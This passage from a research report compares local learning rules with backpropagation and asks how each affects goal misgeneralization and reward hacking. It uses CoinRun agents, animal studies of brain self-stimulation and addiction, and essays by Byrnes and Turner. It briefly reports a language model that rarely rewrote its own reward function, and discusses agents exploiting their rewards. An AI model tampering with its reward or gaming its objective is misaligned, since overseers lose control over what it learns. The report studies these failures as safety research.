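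Feedback alignment can also reverse the order in which a network learns patterns. In linear networks, gradient descent tends to learn the strongest patterns in the data first. Girotti, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2021), in *Convergence Analysis and Implicit Regularization of Feedback Alignment for Deep Linear Networks*, prove that from some starting weights, feedback alignment learns the weakest first. They regard this as a defect, since weak patterns are often noise, and they describe other starting weights that avoid it. But if the coin were a weaker pattern than the wall, learning the weakest first would favour the intended goal. In their networks the patterns don't compete, and the network eventually learns them all. The order would matter more if training stopped early, or if learning one feature removed the error needed to learn the other.

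### What the hidden layers learn

An agent can pursue coins only if its internal representations distinguish them from everything else. In *The Influence of Learning Rule on Representation Dynamics in Wide Neural Networks*, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2022) analysed how such representations develop under five learning schemes, including gradient descent, feedback alignment and an error-modulated Hebbian rule. Their theory is exact for infinitely wide networks, and simulations with 2,000 hidden neurons matched it.

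In all five schemes, the last layer learns from the true error. The schemes differ in the earlier layers, where the Hebbian rule changes each weight in proportion to

error² × pre × post

summed over the training examples. Squaring the error removes its sign. The rule strengthens connections between active neurons more when the network is wrong, but in the same direction whether the prediction was too high or too low. As a result, the hidden layers adapt to the statistics of the inputs and hardly at all to the task, and the last layer does most of the task learning.

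A Hebbian agent in CoinRun might therefore learn to represent whatever is prominent on the screen. If that included the coin, the last layer could divide the credit roughly as the single-layer network does, leaving the coin a modest share. If the hidden layers didn't represent the coin, moving it during training would not help, because the last layer would receive no signal for it. With backpropagation, the hidden layers could learn to detect the coin as soon as a few moved coins made this useful.

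Feedback alignment behaved differently from the Hebbian rule. In a small example with ten random inputs, its internal representation was less suited to the task than gradient descent's at first, but more suited by the end. When Bordelon and Pehlevan made the random feedback initially less similar to the forward weights, the hidden features changed more during training. So we can't assume that local rules in general learn poorer features than backpropagation, or that they would favour the same goals.

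### Sharp and flat solutions

*Beyond accuracy* (Liu, Ghosh and colleagues, 2022) is the most direct comparison of how local rules and backpropagation generalize. The study trained recurrent networks with e-prop, RFLO, MDGL and backpropagation through time, keeping the data, objective and network design the same. The three tasks were recognizing a handwritten digit presented as a sequence, producing a target pattern over time, and judging whether two stimuli separated by a delay matched. The rules mostly reached comparable training accuracy, but the local rules had larger generalization gaps (drops in performance from training to test data), and these gaps varied more between runs.

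Liu and colleagues link this to the sharpness of the solutions, meaning how much a small shift in the weights raises the error. The local rules tended to settle at sharper solutions, and sharper solutions tended to have larger gaps, though the relationship was loose.

To explain this, they split each local update into two parts:

update = ρ × gradient + error

The error part is perpendicular to the gradient, and ρ is the length of the step along the gradient divided by the length of backpropagation's step. In their experiments, ρ was between 0.02 and 0.3. Their theorem limits how sharp a solution a rule can settle at, and this limit is inversely proportional to ρ. At the same learning rate, these values of ρ would make the limit 3 to 50 times as high as backpropagation's.

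In one dimension, near the bottom of a valley with curvature k, a gradient step with learning rate η multiplies the distance to the bottom by 1 − ηk. If η = 0.1 and k = 30, the factor is −2. Each step overshoots the bottom and lands twice as far away, so backpropagation can't stay in the valley. The local rule's factor is 1 − ρηk, which is 0.7 when ρ = 0.1, so it settles there.

The theorem assumes a single output, a squared error measured only at the last step, updates from one example at a time, and convergence to a stable solution with no training error. It also implies that the error part doesn't point in the steepest directions, which matches the measurements. The result is only an upper limit, so sharper solutions are possible but not guaranteed. In the experiments, the same pattern appeared with several outputs and with errors measured throughout the sequence.

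Liu and colleagues tested the explanation by multiplying backpropagation's updates by ρ. Backpropagation then settled at similarly sharp solutions and generalized worse, so the sharpness seems to come from short steps along the gradient rather than from locality itself. Raising the local rule's learning rate to compensate also enlarged the error part of its updates, and the simulation broke down. They suggest starting with a high learning rate and lowering it later.

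Rules based on random noise have the opposite tendency. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Zeroth-Order Optimization Finds Flat Minima*, studied a form of weight perturbation that compares two copies of a network with opposite noise. On average it minimizes

original loss + (λ²/2) × total curvature

where λ is now the size of the noise, and smaller terms are left out. Among equally good solutions, the method therefore favours the flattest. The proof requires a convex loss, one with a single valley, but curvature also fell when they fine-tuned a language model this way.

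In the two-layer coin and wall network, this tendency changes which goal is learned. A solution that relies only on the wall has twice the total curvature of one that relies only on the coin, because the wall's stronger input amplifies any noise in its weights. With small learning steps, weight perturbation first learns the wall, as backpropagation does, and then slowly shifts to the coin. If λ = 0.1, the shift takes dozens of times as long as the initial learning. If training stopped as soon as the reward levelled off, the agent would still pursue the wall. Nobody knows whether the coin or the wall is the flatter solution in CoinRun itself.

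### A generalization gap is not a wrong goal

A larger generalization gap doesn't mean that a network has learned the wrong goal. Suppose one agent has learned the right goal and reaches the coin in every training level, but in only 80 percent of new ones because it falls into unfamiliar pits. Its gap is 20 points. A second agent reaches the coin in every training level and in every new level where the coin lies at the end, so it has no gap on ordinary new levels. But it runs past the coin when the coin is anywhere else, because it has learned the wrong goal.

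Mila's *Generalization Properties of Biologically-Plausible Temporal Credit Assignment Rules*, a plain-language account of work by Liu and colleagues, notes that unseen data can be either held-out examples of the same kind or data from a changed distribution. Goal misgeneralization concerns the second. Liu and colleagues caution that curvature describes only the area immediately around a solution, so it may reveal little about a change as large as moving the coin.

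Their results still give some reason to expect differences between rules. If local rules reach more varied solutions from run to run, the goals they learn may vary more too. A designer who found that one trained agent pursued the coin could then be less confident that the next one would.

### Robustness tests and their weak attacks

In *Toward Spiking Neural Network Local Learning Modules Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Lin and Sengupta (2025) trained spiking networks to classify images using backpropagation, feedback alignment, direct feedback alignment or separate errors for each layer. They then altered each pixel slightly in the direction that should raise the network's error most. The locally trained networks lost less accuracy than those trained with backpropagation, especially on CIFAR-10.

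Much of this apparent robustness came from a weak attack. To find the most harmful change, the attacker needs the gradient of the error with respect to the image. The attack on a locally trained network computed this gradient through the same random feedback used in training, so it often changed pixels in the wrong direction. Lin and Sengupta confirmed this by replacing more and more of the exact backward weights with random ones, which made the attack steadily weaker. They then copied each network's weights into a version with an exact backward pass, and the attack designed on that version did far more damage.

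The locally trained networks were also less accurate on unaltered images. On CIFAR-10, the networks without recurrent connections reached 74.5 percent with backpropagation, 71.2 percent with feedback alignment, 68.2 percent with direct feedback alignment and 63.2 percent with separate errors for each layer. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2024) found in *Benchmarking Spiking Neural Network Learning Methods with Varying Locality* that adding recurrent connections also made spiking networks more robust.

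These tests don't measure goals, but the same mistake could affect a search for wrong goals. Langosco and colleagues used gradients to map which parts of the screen mattered most to the critic, and the end wall stood out at least as much as the coin. Anyone who made such a map using a locally trained agent's random feedback might miss the wall. The auditor should instead use the exact gradient, which software can compute from a copy of the weights even if the agent never learned from it.

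### Comparing the rules on CoinRun

None of these studies shows which goal a three-factor agent would learn in CoinRun. To find out, an experimenter could train copies of one network with each rule, on levels where the coin always lies by the wall, until they earned the same reward. The experimenter would then test them on levels where the coin is away from the wall, and record how often each agent reached the coin and how often it reached the wall. Each rule would need several agents, because in the two-input example feedback alignment led some networks to the coin and others to the wall.

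The main obstacle is training time. The original agent needed 200 million steps even with backpropagation, and training a network of that size with a broadcast reward would take many more. Starting both agents from the same pretrained visual layers would make the task easier, but those layers would already determine how prominent the coin and the wall were. The experimenter should therefore repeat the comparison with several sets of visual layers, and again with the coin moved in a few training levels. If moving the coin in 2 percent of levels teaches both agents to pursue it, varying the training levels would be a more practical remedy than changing the learning rule.

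## What animals show, and what they cannot show

A three-factor agent would need a very long time to learn a game like CoinRun from a broadcast reward alone. Animals learn much harder tasks, and many neuroscientists think they do so with local plasticity, which would make them the most capable learners that use local rules. Animals also fail in ways that resemble the failures of artificial agents.

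The worked examples in this section are calculations made for this report, not published results.

### What counts as reward for an animal

A rat has no written reward function, so the terms "measured reward" and "intended outcome" need adapting. The measured reward is the signal that trains the rat's synapses. Food and warmth normally raise this signal. The intended outcome can be either what a trainer wants the rat to do or survival and reproduction, which natural selection favoured without intending anything.

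Evolution produced brains that reward intermediate things such as food, warmth, play and exploration, rather than survival and reproduction directly. According to an essay in the magazine Asterisk, a direct signal would come too late, because the animal would already be dead or have failed to mate. An animal can get any of these intermediate rewards without improving its chances of survival, just as the boat earned points without finishing the race.

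### A pedal wired to the brain

Olds and Milner reported in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (1954) that rats would keep pressing a lever when the only reward was a brief electrical pulse to the brain. Olds described later experiments in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (1958). Without stimulation, a rat pressed the pedal by accident about 25 times in the first hour and at most about five times an hour after that. When a press delivered a rewarding pulse, the rate rose to 200 or more an hour, and with electrodes in one region it reached 7,000.

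One rat with an electrode in its hypothalamus pressed a pedal more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then started again at the same rate. In another test, rats had to cross an electrified grid to reach the next pedal. Well-fed rats endured much more painful shocks for a pulse of brain stimulation than rats that hadn't eaten for 24 hours endured for food.

This is the closest animal counterpart to reward hacking. The pulse raises the measured reward, but a rat that presses 2,000 times an hour has little time to do what it needs to survive. However, the experimenters built the exploit and put it where the rat would step on it, so the result is weak evidence of how readily an animal finds an exploit by itself.

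The effect also depended on where the electrode was. Of 76 electrodes spread through the midbrain and forebrain, 36 made rats approach the pedal and 11 made them avoid it. One rat with an electrode farther forward in the brain pressed the pedal 1,000 times in an hour when it had access for an hour a day, but only 1,000 times over 24 hours when it had access all day.

More recent experiments use light to activate only dopamine neurons. Rossi, Sukharnikova and colleagues (2013), in *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra*, found that, unlike mice pressing a lever for food, mice pressing for this stimulation didn't slow down over time. Ilango, Kesner and colleagues (2014), in *Phasic excitation of ventral tegmental dopamine neurons potentiates the initiation of conditioned approach behavior*, found that mice soon pressed less once the lever stopped delivering it.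 These mice behaved like learners following a misplaced reward.

### Coins, pecks and instinct

In *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961), two professional animal trainers described pigs and raccoons that had learned to put large coins in a bank for food. After a while, the pigs began dropping the coins and pushing them along the ground with their snouts, and the raccoons began rubbing them together, which is how each species handles food. One pig eventually took about 10 minutes to move four coins six feet and no longer got enough to eat.

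A textbook page from Macmillan calls this pattern instinctual drift. Like the drift of a biased three-factor rule, it leads a learner toward behaviour that its measured reward doesn't favour. It isn't reward hacking, because the pig earned less food as well as delivering fewer coins, and it isn't goal misgeneralization, because the habit grew in the same situation in which the pig had trained.

Pigeons make a similar mistake in a more controlled setting. If a disc lights up shortly before each delivery of grain, pigeons start to peck the disc, even though the grain would come anyway. In 1969 David and Harriet Williams changed the setup so that a peck cancelled the grain, and their pigeons kept pecking.

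A simple model shows how a bird could do this even if it predicted food perfectly. Suppose it pecks on a fraction q of trials, so that food follows the light on 1 − q of them. An accurate critic gives the light the value

V = 1 − q

If an inborn link makes the bird peck with probability V, then q = 1 − q, so q = 0.5 and the bird loses half its food. A policy gradient learner without this link would stop pecking, because pecking earns 0 and holding back earns 1. Training the bird's critic by backpropagation would change nothing, because the critic is already right and the fault is in the fixed link from prediction to action.

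Real pigeons are partly sensitive to losing food when they peck. In *The Role Of The Response-Reinforcer Contingency In Negative Automaintenance*, Schwartz and Williams gave each pigeon two kinds of trial. Pecking a red disc cancelled the food, while a white disc brought food equally often whatever the bird did. The pigeons responded to the difference, but they never stopped pecking the red disc. In *Two Different Kinds Of Key Peck In The Pigeon* (1972), the same researchers found that the rate of long pecks depended on their consequences and the rate of short pecks did not. They proposed that short pecks are part of the pigeon's normal feeding pattern and that food strengthens them directly.

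Nobody has traced the short pecks to a bias at the synapses, and an inherited feeding circuit explains them at least as well. Comparing them to unsupervised bias, and the long pecks to the covariance between reward and behaviour, is therefore speculative. The type of reward also matters. *Sign-tracking (autoshaping) in rats* (Kearns and Weiss, 2004) reported that rats eagerly approached a lever that signalled food but not one that signalled an injection of cocaine. If the habit came only from a broadcast number, we would expect both levers to attract the rats.

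### Habits that outlast their reward

Some animals go on working for a reward they no longer want. Suppose a rat has learned to press a lever for cheese, and an experimenter then makes the cheese repulsive by pairing it with a drug that causes nausea. Redish (2021) explains in *Addiction from a Computational Perspective* that a rat with limited training stops pressing, whereas a rat with extended training keeps pressing.

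The usual explanation is that the two rats choose in different ways. The first one plans. It predicts that the lever will bring cheese and looks up the current value of cheese. That value has dropped from 1 to, say, −1, so the rat doesn't press. The second relies on a stored value for pressing the lever, which is still 1 because it can change only when the rat presses and experiences the result. Damage to particular brain areas can switch a rat from one way of choosing to the other.

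The second rat's failure is closest to goal misgeneralization, because the reward was correct throughout training and the mistake appears only when the situation changes. But Shah and colleagues reserve that term for agents that competently pursue a wrong goal, and this rat may have only a habit, not a goal. An agent trained with PPO and backpropagation would fail in the same way if the designer changed the value of its reward without letting it experience the change, so the failure depends on whether the agent plans rather than on how it assigns credit.

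### A dose that prediction can't cancel

In *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (2004), the neuroscientist A. David Redish explains addiction using the temporal-difference error, which falls to zero once an animal predicts its reward correctly. Cocaine raises dopamine directly, so if dopamine carries the error, a dose creates a positive error however well the animal has predicted it. This account differs from reward hacking, which addiction resembles at first sight because a drug produces the signal that food would normally produce.

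Redish calls this extra surge D. Leaving out the discount for delay, the error on taking the drug is

δ = reward + value of the new situation − value of the old situation + D

but never less than D. The value of the situation that led to the drug then changes by η × δ, where η is the learning rate. Once the animal predicts the drug's ordinary reward, δ equals D, so the value rises by η × D with every dose.

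Suppose the drug has an ordinary reward of 1, which the animal already predicts. Let D be 0.2 and η be 0.5, and let the episode end with the dose. At the first dose, the ordinary error is 1 − 1 = 0, so δ is 0.2 and the value rises by 0.1 to 1.1. At the second dose, the ordinary error is 1 − 1.1 = −0.1. Adding D would give 0.1, but δ can't fall below 0.2, so it is 0.2 again and the value rises to 1.2. The third dose raises it to 1.3. The last column of the table shows what happens if the same 0.2 is instead part of the reward and the error can fall to zero.

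| Dose | Value with a drug surge | Value with a larger reward |
|---|---|---|
| before | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 1.100 | 1.100 |
| 2 | 1.200 | 1.150 |
| 3 | 1.300 | 1.175 |
| 100 | 11.000 | 1.200 |

An animal that could choose food worth 2 instead would come to prefer the drug after 11 doses. It would then earn 1 per choice, or 1.2 counting the surge as reward, down from 2. Measured reward falls, so this late stage isn't reward hacking. Redish's simulated drug had an ordinary reward of 1.0 and a surge of only 0.025. In the model, an animal starts taking the drug because of the ordinary reward and can't stop because of the surge.

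In 1988, the economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy proposed that addicts rationally maximize value over time but give little weight to the distant benefits of quitting. That would be reward hacking, with health as the intended outcome. Redish points out that if the drug's value keeps growing, as his own theory holds, users should become less and less sensitive to its price. The theory of rational addiction doesn't predict this.

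Redish thought it "highly unlikely" that the value really grows without limit, because the brain compensates for repeated doses. In a variant of the model, each dose made all rewards and surges 1 percent less effective. With that change, the value in the example would level off just below 11. The animal would still end up preferring the drug to much larger rewards.

### The evidence from blocking

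The model predicts that animals will show blocking with food but not with drugs. Blocking is an animal's failure to learn about a second cue when the first already predicts the reward. In that situation, the error is zero with food. With a drug, it is at least 0.2, so in the example the second cue would gain 0.1 with each dose.

In 2007 Leigh Panlilio, Eric Thorndike and Charles Schindler tested this with cocaine, and their rats did show blocking. A second test also went against the model. In *Learning that a cocaine reward is smaller than expected*, Marks, Kearns and colleagues (2010) trained rats to press two levers for equal doses of cocaine, then removed one lever and reduced the dose on the other. The model predicted that the remaining lever would gain value, because even a small dose produces a positive error. Redish acknowledges that the data did not fit this prediction.

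One reply is that most rats that take drugs aren't addicted. Jaffe and colleagues (2014), in *The Absence of blocking in nicotine high-responders*, gave 134 rats either food or nicotine, then tested how strongly they would press a lever for the second cue alone. With food, presses on the active lever made up 59 percent of the total for a blocked cue and 69 percent for an unblocked one. With nicotine, the two percentages did not differ significantly. Redish describes the result more narrowly, saying that most rats showed normal blocking with nicotine and only those that responded strongly to the drug did not, although the same rats showed blocking with food.

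This reply could make the model too easy to defend, since any rat that shows blocking could be counted as not addicted. A stricter test would first identify the addicted rats by another measure, such as whether they cross an electrified floor for the drug, and then check them for blocking. Some rats choose cocaine even when they could have saccharin, a sweetener. Redish notes that nobody knows whether these are also the rats that fail to show blocking.

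The other reply is to change the model. *A Neurocomputational Model for Cocaine Addiction* (Dezfouli et al., 2009) adds a threshold for reward that rises with long drug use, and this version does predict blocking with cocaine. Another prediction, that after training there is one surge of dopamine at the cue and another at the drug, has held up better, and researchers have recorded both surges. But they occur in neighbouring parts of the same brain area, a pattern that a single broadcast signal wouldn't produce.

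By 2021 Redish regarded the excess surge as one of several possible causes of addiction, alongside overlearned habits, mistaken beliefs about a drug and neglect of the future. *Rethinking computational models of addiction* (2025) goes further and suggests that temporal-difference models may poorly match what people with addictions experience. The 2004 model is therefore best read as a precise account of how a third factor could go wrong, and it may apply to only some animals.

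### Tampering with the third factor

Designers worry that a capable agent might tamper with its own reward. If a drug's surge merely adds to the error, it has the same effect as raising the reward, even though the drug acts on the third factor, after the brain has compared reward with expectation. Reward plus 0.2 minus value is the same number whether the 0.2 is added before or after the subtraction. In both cases the value levels off at 1.2, as in the last column of the table.

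The runaway growth comes from the floor, the assumption that disappointment can't cancel the surge. This assumption has some biological support. Dopamine neurons can't fire less than zero times a second, and Redish notes that their dips when a reward fails to arrive are much smaller than their bursts. NIDA (2019), the US drug abuse institute, summarizes an experiment on rats that had given themselves cocaine. Their dopamine neurons no longer fired less when an expected reward was missing, but they also responded weakly, and at the wrong times, to unexpected rewards. Rutgers' *Amid Cocaine Addiction, the Brain Struggles to Evaluate Which Behaviors Will Be Rewarding* reports a similar dampening in people. Long-term drug use seems to weaken the error signal in both directions, which the 2004 model leaves out.

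An agent trained with backpropagation can have the same fault. PPO computes an error from its critic and multiplies the policy gradient by that error. If a bug kept the error at 0.2 or above whenever the agent took a certain action, and the critic also learned from that error, the critic's value estimate would grow without limit, as the rat's does.

The form of the local rule still matters when a surge doesn't depend on behaviour. A constant surge, like the broken sensor, shifts the average update under gated Hebbian learning but not under R-max. But if a surge of 0.2 comes only when the one-neuron agent takes the exploit, and the agent has a 50% chance of taking it, the average update under both R-max and backpropagation shifts an extra 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 toward the exploit, as if the exploit's reward had risen from 1.2 to 1.4.

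In practice, the larger difference is that a brain's third factor is easier to reach. It is a chemical signal that drugs or an electrode can change. The error that trains a language model is a number in a program outside the model, so the model would first have to gain access to that program. Even with access to a copy of its training code, the model in Anthropic's experiment very rarely altered its reward function. An animal also learns all the time, so the first dose can affect its next choice, but a language model with fixed weights would learn nothing from a changed reward until training resumed. A robot that learns continuously would be more like the animal in this respect, whether it learned on a neuromorphic chip or with backpropagation.

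### Byrnes on the reward slot

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, thinks that some future AI will learn much as the brain does and that nobody knows how to make it safe. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, which updates a 2022 series, Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The cortex and several other areas start out knowing almost nothing and learn throughout life. The hypothalamus and brainstem are mostly innate and supply the rewards.

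Programmers who built a brain-like system would have to fill what Byrnes calls the reward function slot, and the wrong code there would produce an AI that is indifferent to human welfare. Byrnes sees no principled line between cleverly meeting a specification and exploiting a loophole in it, so a learner good at one will also be good at the other. Today's language models often follow instructions in a common-sense way, and Byrnes thinks this is because they learned mainly by imitating people. A brain-like system would not learn that way, so Byrnes does not expect it to show the same common sense.

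Innate circuits can't contain the concept of a friend, so it is unclear how the brain rewards something as abstract as friendship. Byrnes proposes that parts of the learning system predict what the innate circuits are about to do, such as trigger laughter or tears. By learning which thoughts come before these reactions, these parts would connect learned concepts to innate rewards. According to Asterisk, Byrnes expects there to be hundreds to thousands of such predictors. Asterisk also mentions the fruit fly, which has about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, as a sign that brains use many training signals. If they do, a single third factor poorly describes what trains an animal.

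One objection is that the cortex may not start from scratch. Byrnes acknowledges that most evolutionary psychologists, including Steven Pinker, believe in innate cognitive modules. If they are right, human motives needn't all come from rewards. The sympathetic essay in Asterisk calls the theory's details far from validated, and adds that the theory has little bearing on AI safety if language models turn out to be enough for general intelligence, which Byrnes doubts.

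Byrnes's argument does not rely on local plasticity. Byrnes uses "brain-like" to mean an agent that keeps learning, models the world and plans toward reward. Designers could train such an agent's networks with backpropagation and would still have to specify its reward function. If Byrnes is right, replacing backpropagation with a three-factor rule would not change the main problem.

### Turner on reward and goals

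While Byrnes asks what reward to give an agent, Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, argued in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, that people often misunderstand what reward does to an agent. Suppose someone rewards a robot each time it puts litter in a bin. The reward strengthens the computations its network is running at that moment, which are about litter and bins. The robot may come to seek tidy rooms without seeking reward, which it may not even represent.

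Three-factor rules make Turner's view easy to see. In the one-neuron agent, reward appears in the formula for changing the weight but not in the formula for firing, which depends only on the weight. The overtrained rat also fits this view, because it keeps pressing out of a habit that reward built, even after the cheese has become repulsive. Similarly, most people who have never taken heroin don't seek it, however strong a reward signal it would produce.

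Animals that have already experienced the reward are harder to reconcile with Turner's argument. Olds trained hungry rats to run through a maze to a pedal that stimulated their brains. Their first run took over 100 seconds on the first day and about 12 on the fourth, before they had received any stimulation that day. These rats were heading for the stimulation itself, or at least for the pedal that delivered it. Turner's argument explains why an agent might not seek a direct source of reward before experiencing it, but once it has, it may well learn to do so.

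The argument also depends on how an agent chooses its actions. It works best for agents like the one-neuron example, whose policy contains no prediction of reward. An agent that plans by comparing the rewards it predicts for different actions does aim at reward, or at its own estimate of reward, because its designers built it that way. Byrnes, who also distinguishes an agent's reward from its goals, expects brain-like AI to plan. Anthropic's model also complicates the argument, because it sometimes, though rarely, rewrote its reward function although it had never been rewarded for doing so.

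Even if Turner is right, a faulty reward still does damage. The boat circles the lagoon whether the agent steering it seeks points or has only learned to circle. But we would predict different behavior from these two agents in a new situation. If the points disappeared, the agent that sought points would leave the lagoon, while the other would stay until further training changed its habit. Both backpropagation and three-factor rules could produce either kind of agent.

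### Too many differences at once

A rat differs from an agent trained with PPO in many ways. Its brain has separate systems for planning, habits and instinctive reactions, and these can favor different actions. Its rewards evolved over millions of years, and it has prior experience when the experiment starts. Its synapses probably follow local learning rules, although nobody has established which ones. When the rat fails in a way that the artificial agent doesn't, any of these differences could be the reason.

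One recent experiment shows how much behaviour can differ under the same learning rule. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Superior colliculus modulates the compulsion in a model of addiction with foot-shock*, let mice poke their noses into a hole to trigger a laser that activated their dopamine neurons. Later, every third laser pulse came with a shock to the feet. Depending on the group, between 30 and 50 percent of the mice persisted despite the shocks, and the rest cut back. Both kinds of mice had similar pain thresholds and were willing to work equally hard for the laser, although the persistent ones had already used it more during training.

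Yang and colleagues then used a drug to quiet neurons in the superior colliculus, a midbrain area that helps to trigger defensive reactions. The number of persistent mice rose from 6 to 16 out of 20. Activating the area in another group lowered the number from 12 to 7 out of 24. As far as anyone knows, all these mice had the same kind of synapses and the same artificial reward. Changing the activity of one area was enough to make some mice persist that had previously given up, so persistence under punishment isn't a distinctive sign of three-factor learning.

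The test can also determine what an animal appears to want. In one common procedure, a rat must press a lever once for the first dose of cocaine, twice for the second, four times for the third and so on. Under this procedure, rats will press more times for cocaine than for saccharin. But when Serge Ahmed's laboratory let rats choose between the two, they reliably took the saccharin. Ahmed (2010) points out in *Validation crisis in animal models of drug addiction* that standard experiments leave animals with nothing to do but take the drug. An experimenter who saw only results from such experiments might conclude that the rats' learning had gone badly wrong, when the rats had no better option.

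Simulation could separate causes that animal experiments mix together. An experimenter could give two artificial agents the same network, food and drug, and train one with a three-factor rule and the other with backpropagation. In both agents, the error couldn't fall below D after a dose. If both gave up the food for the drug, this floor on the error would be the cause. The experimenter could then remove the floor, or add an inborn link from prediction to action like the pigeon's, and see whether the two agents still failed in the same way.
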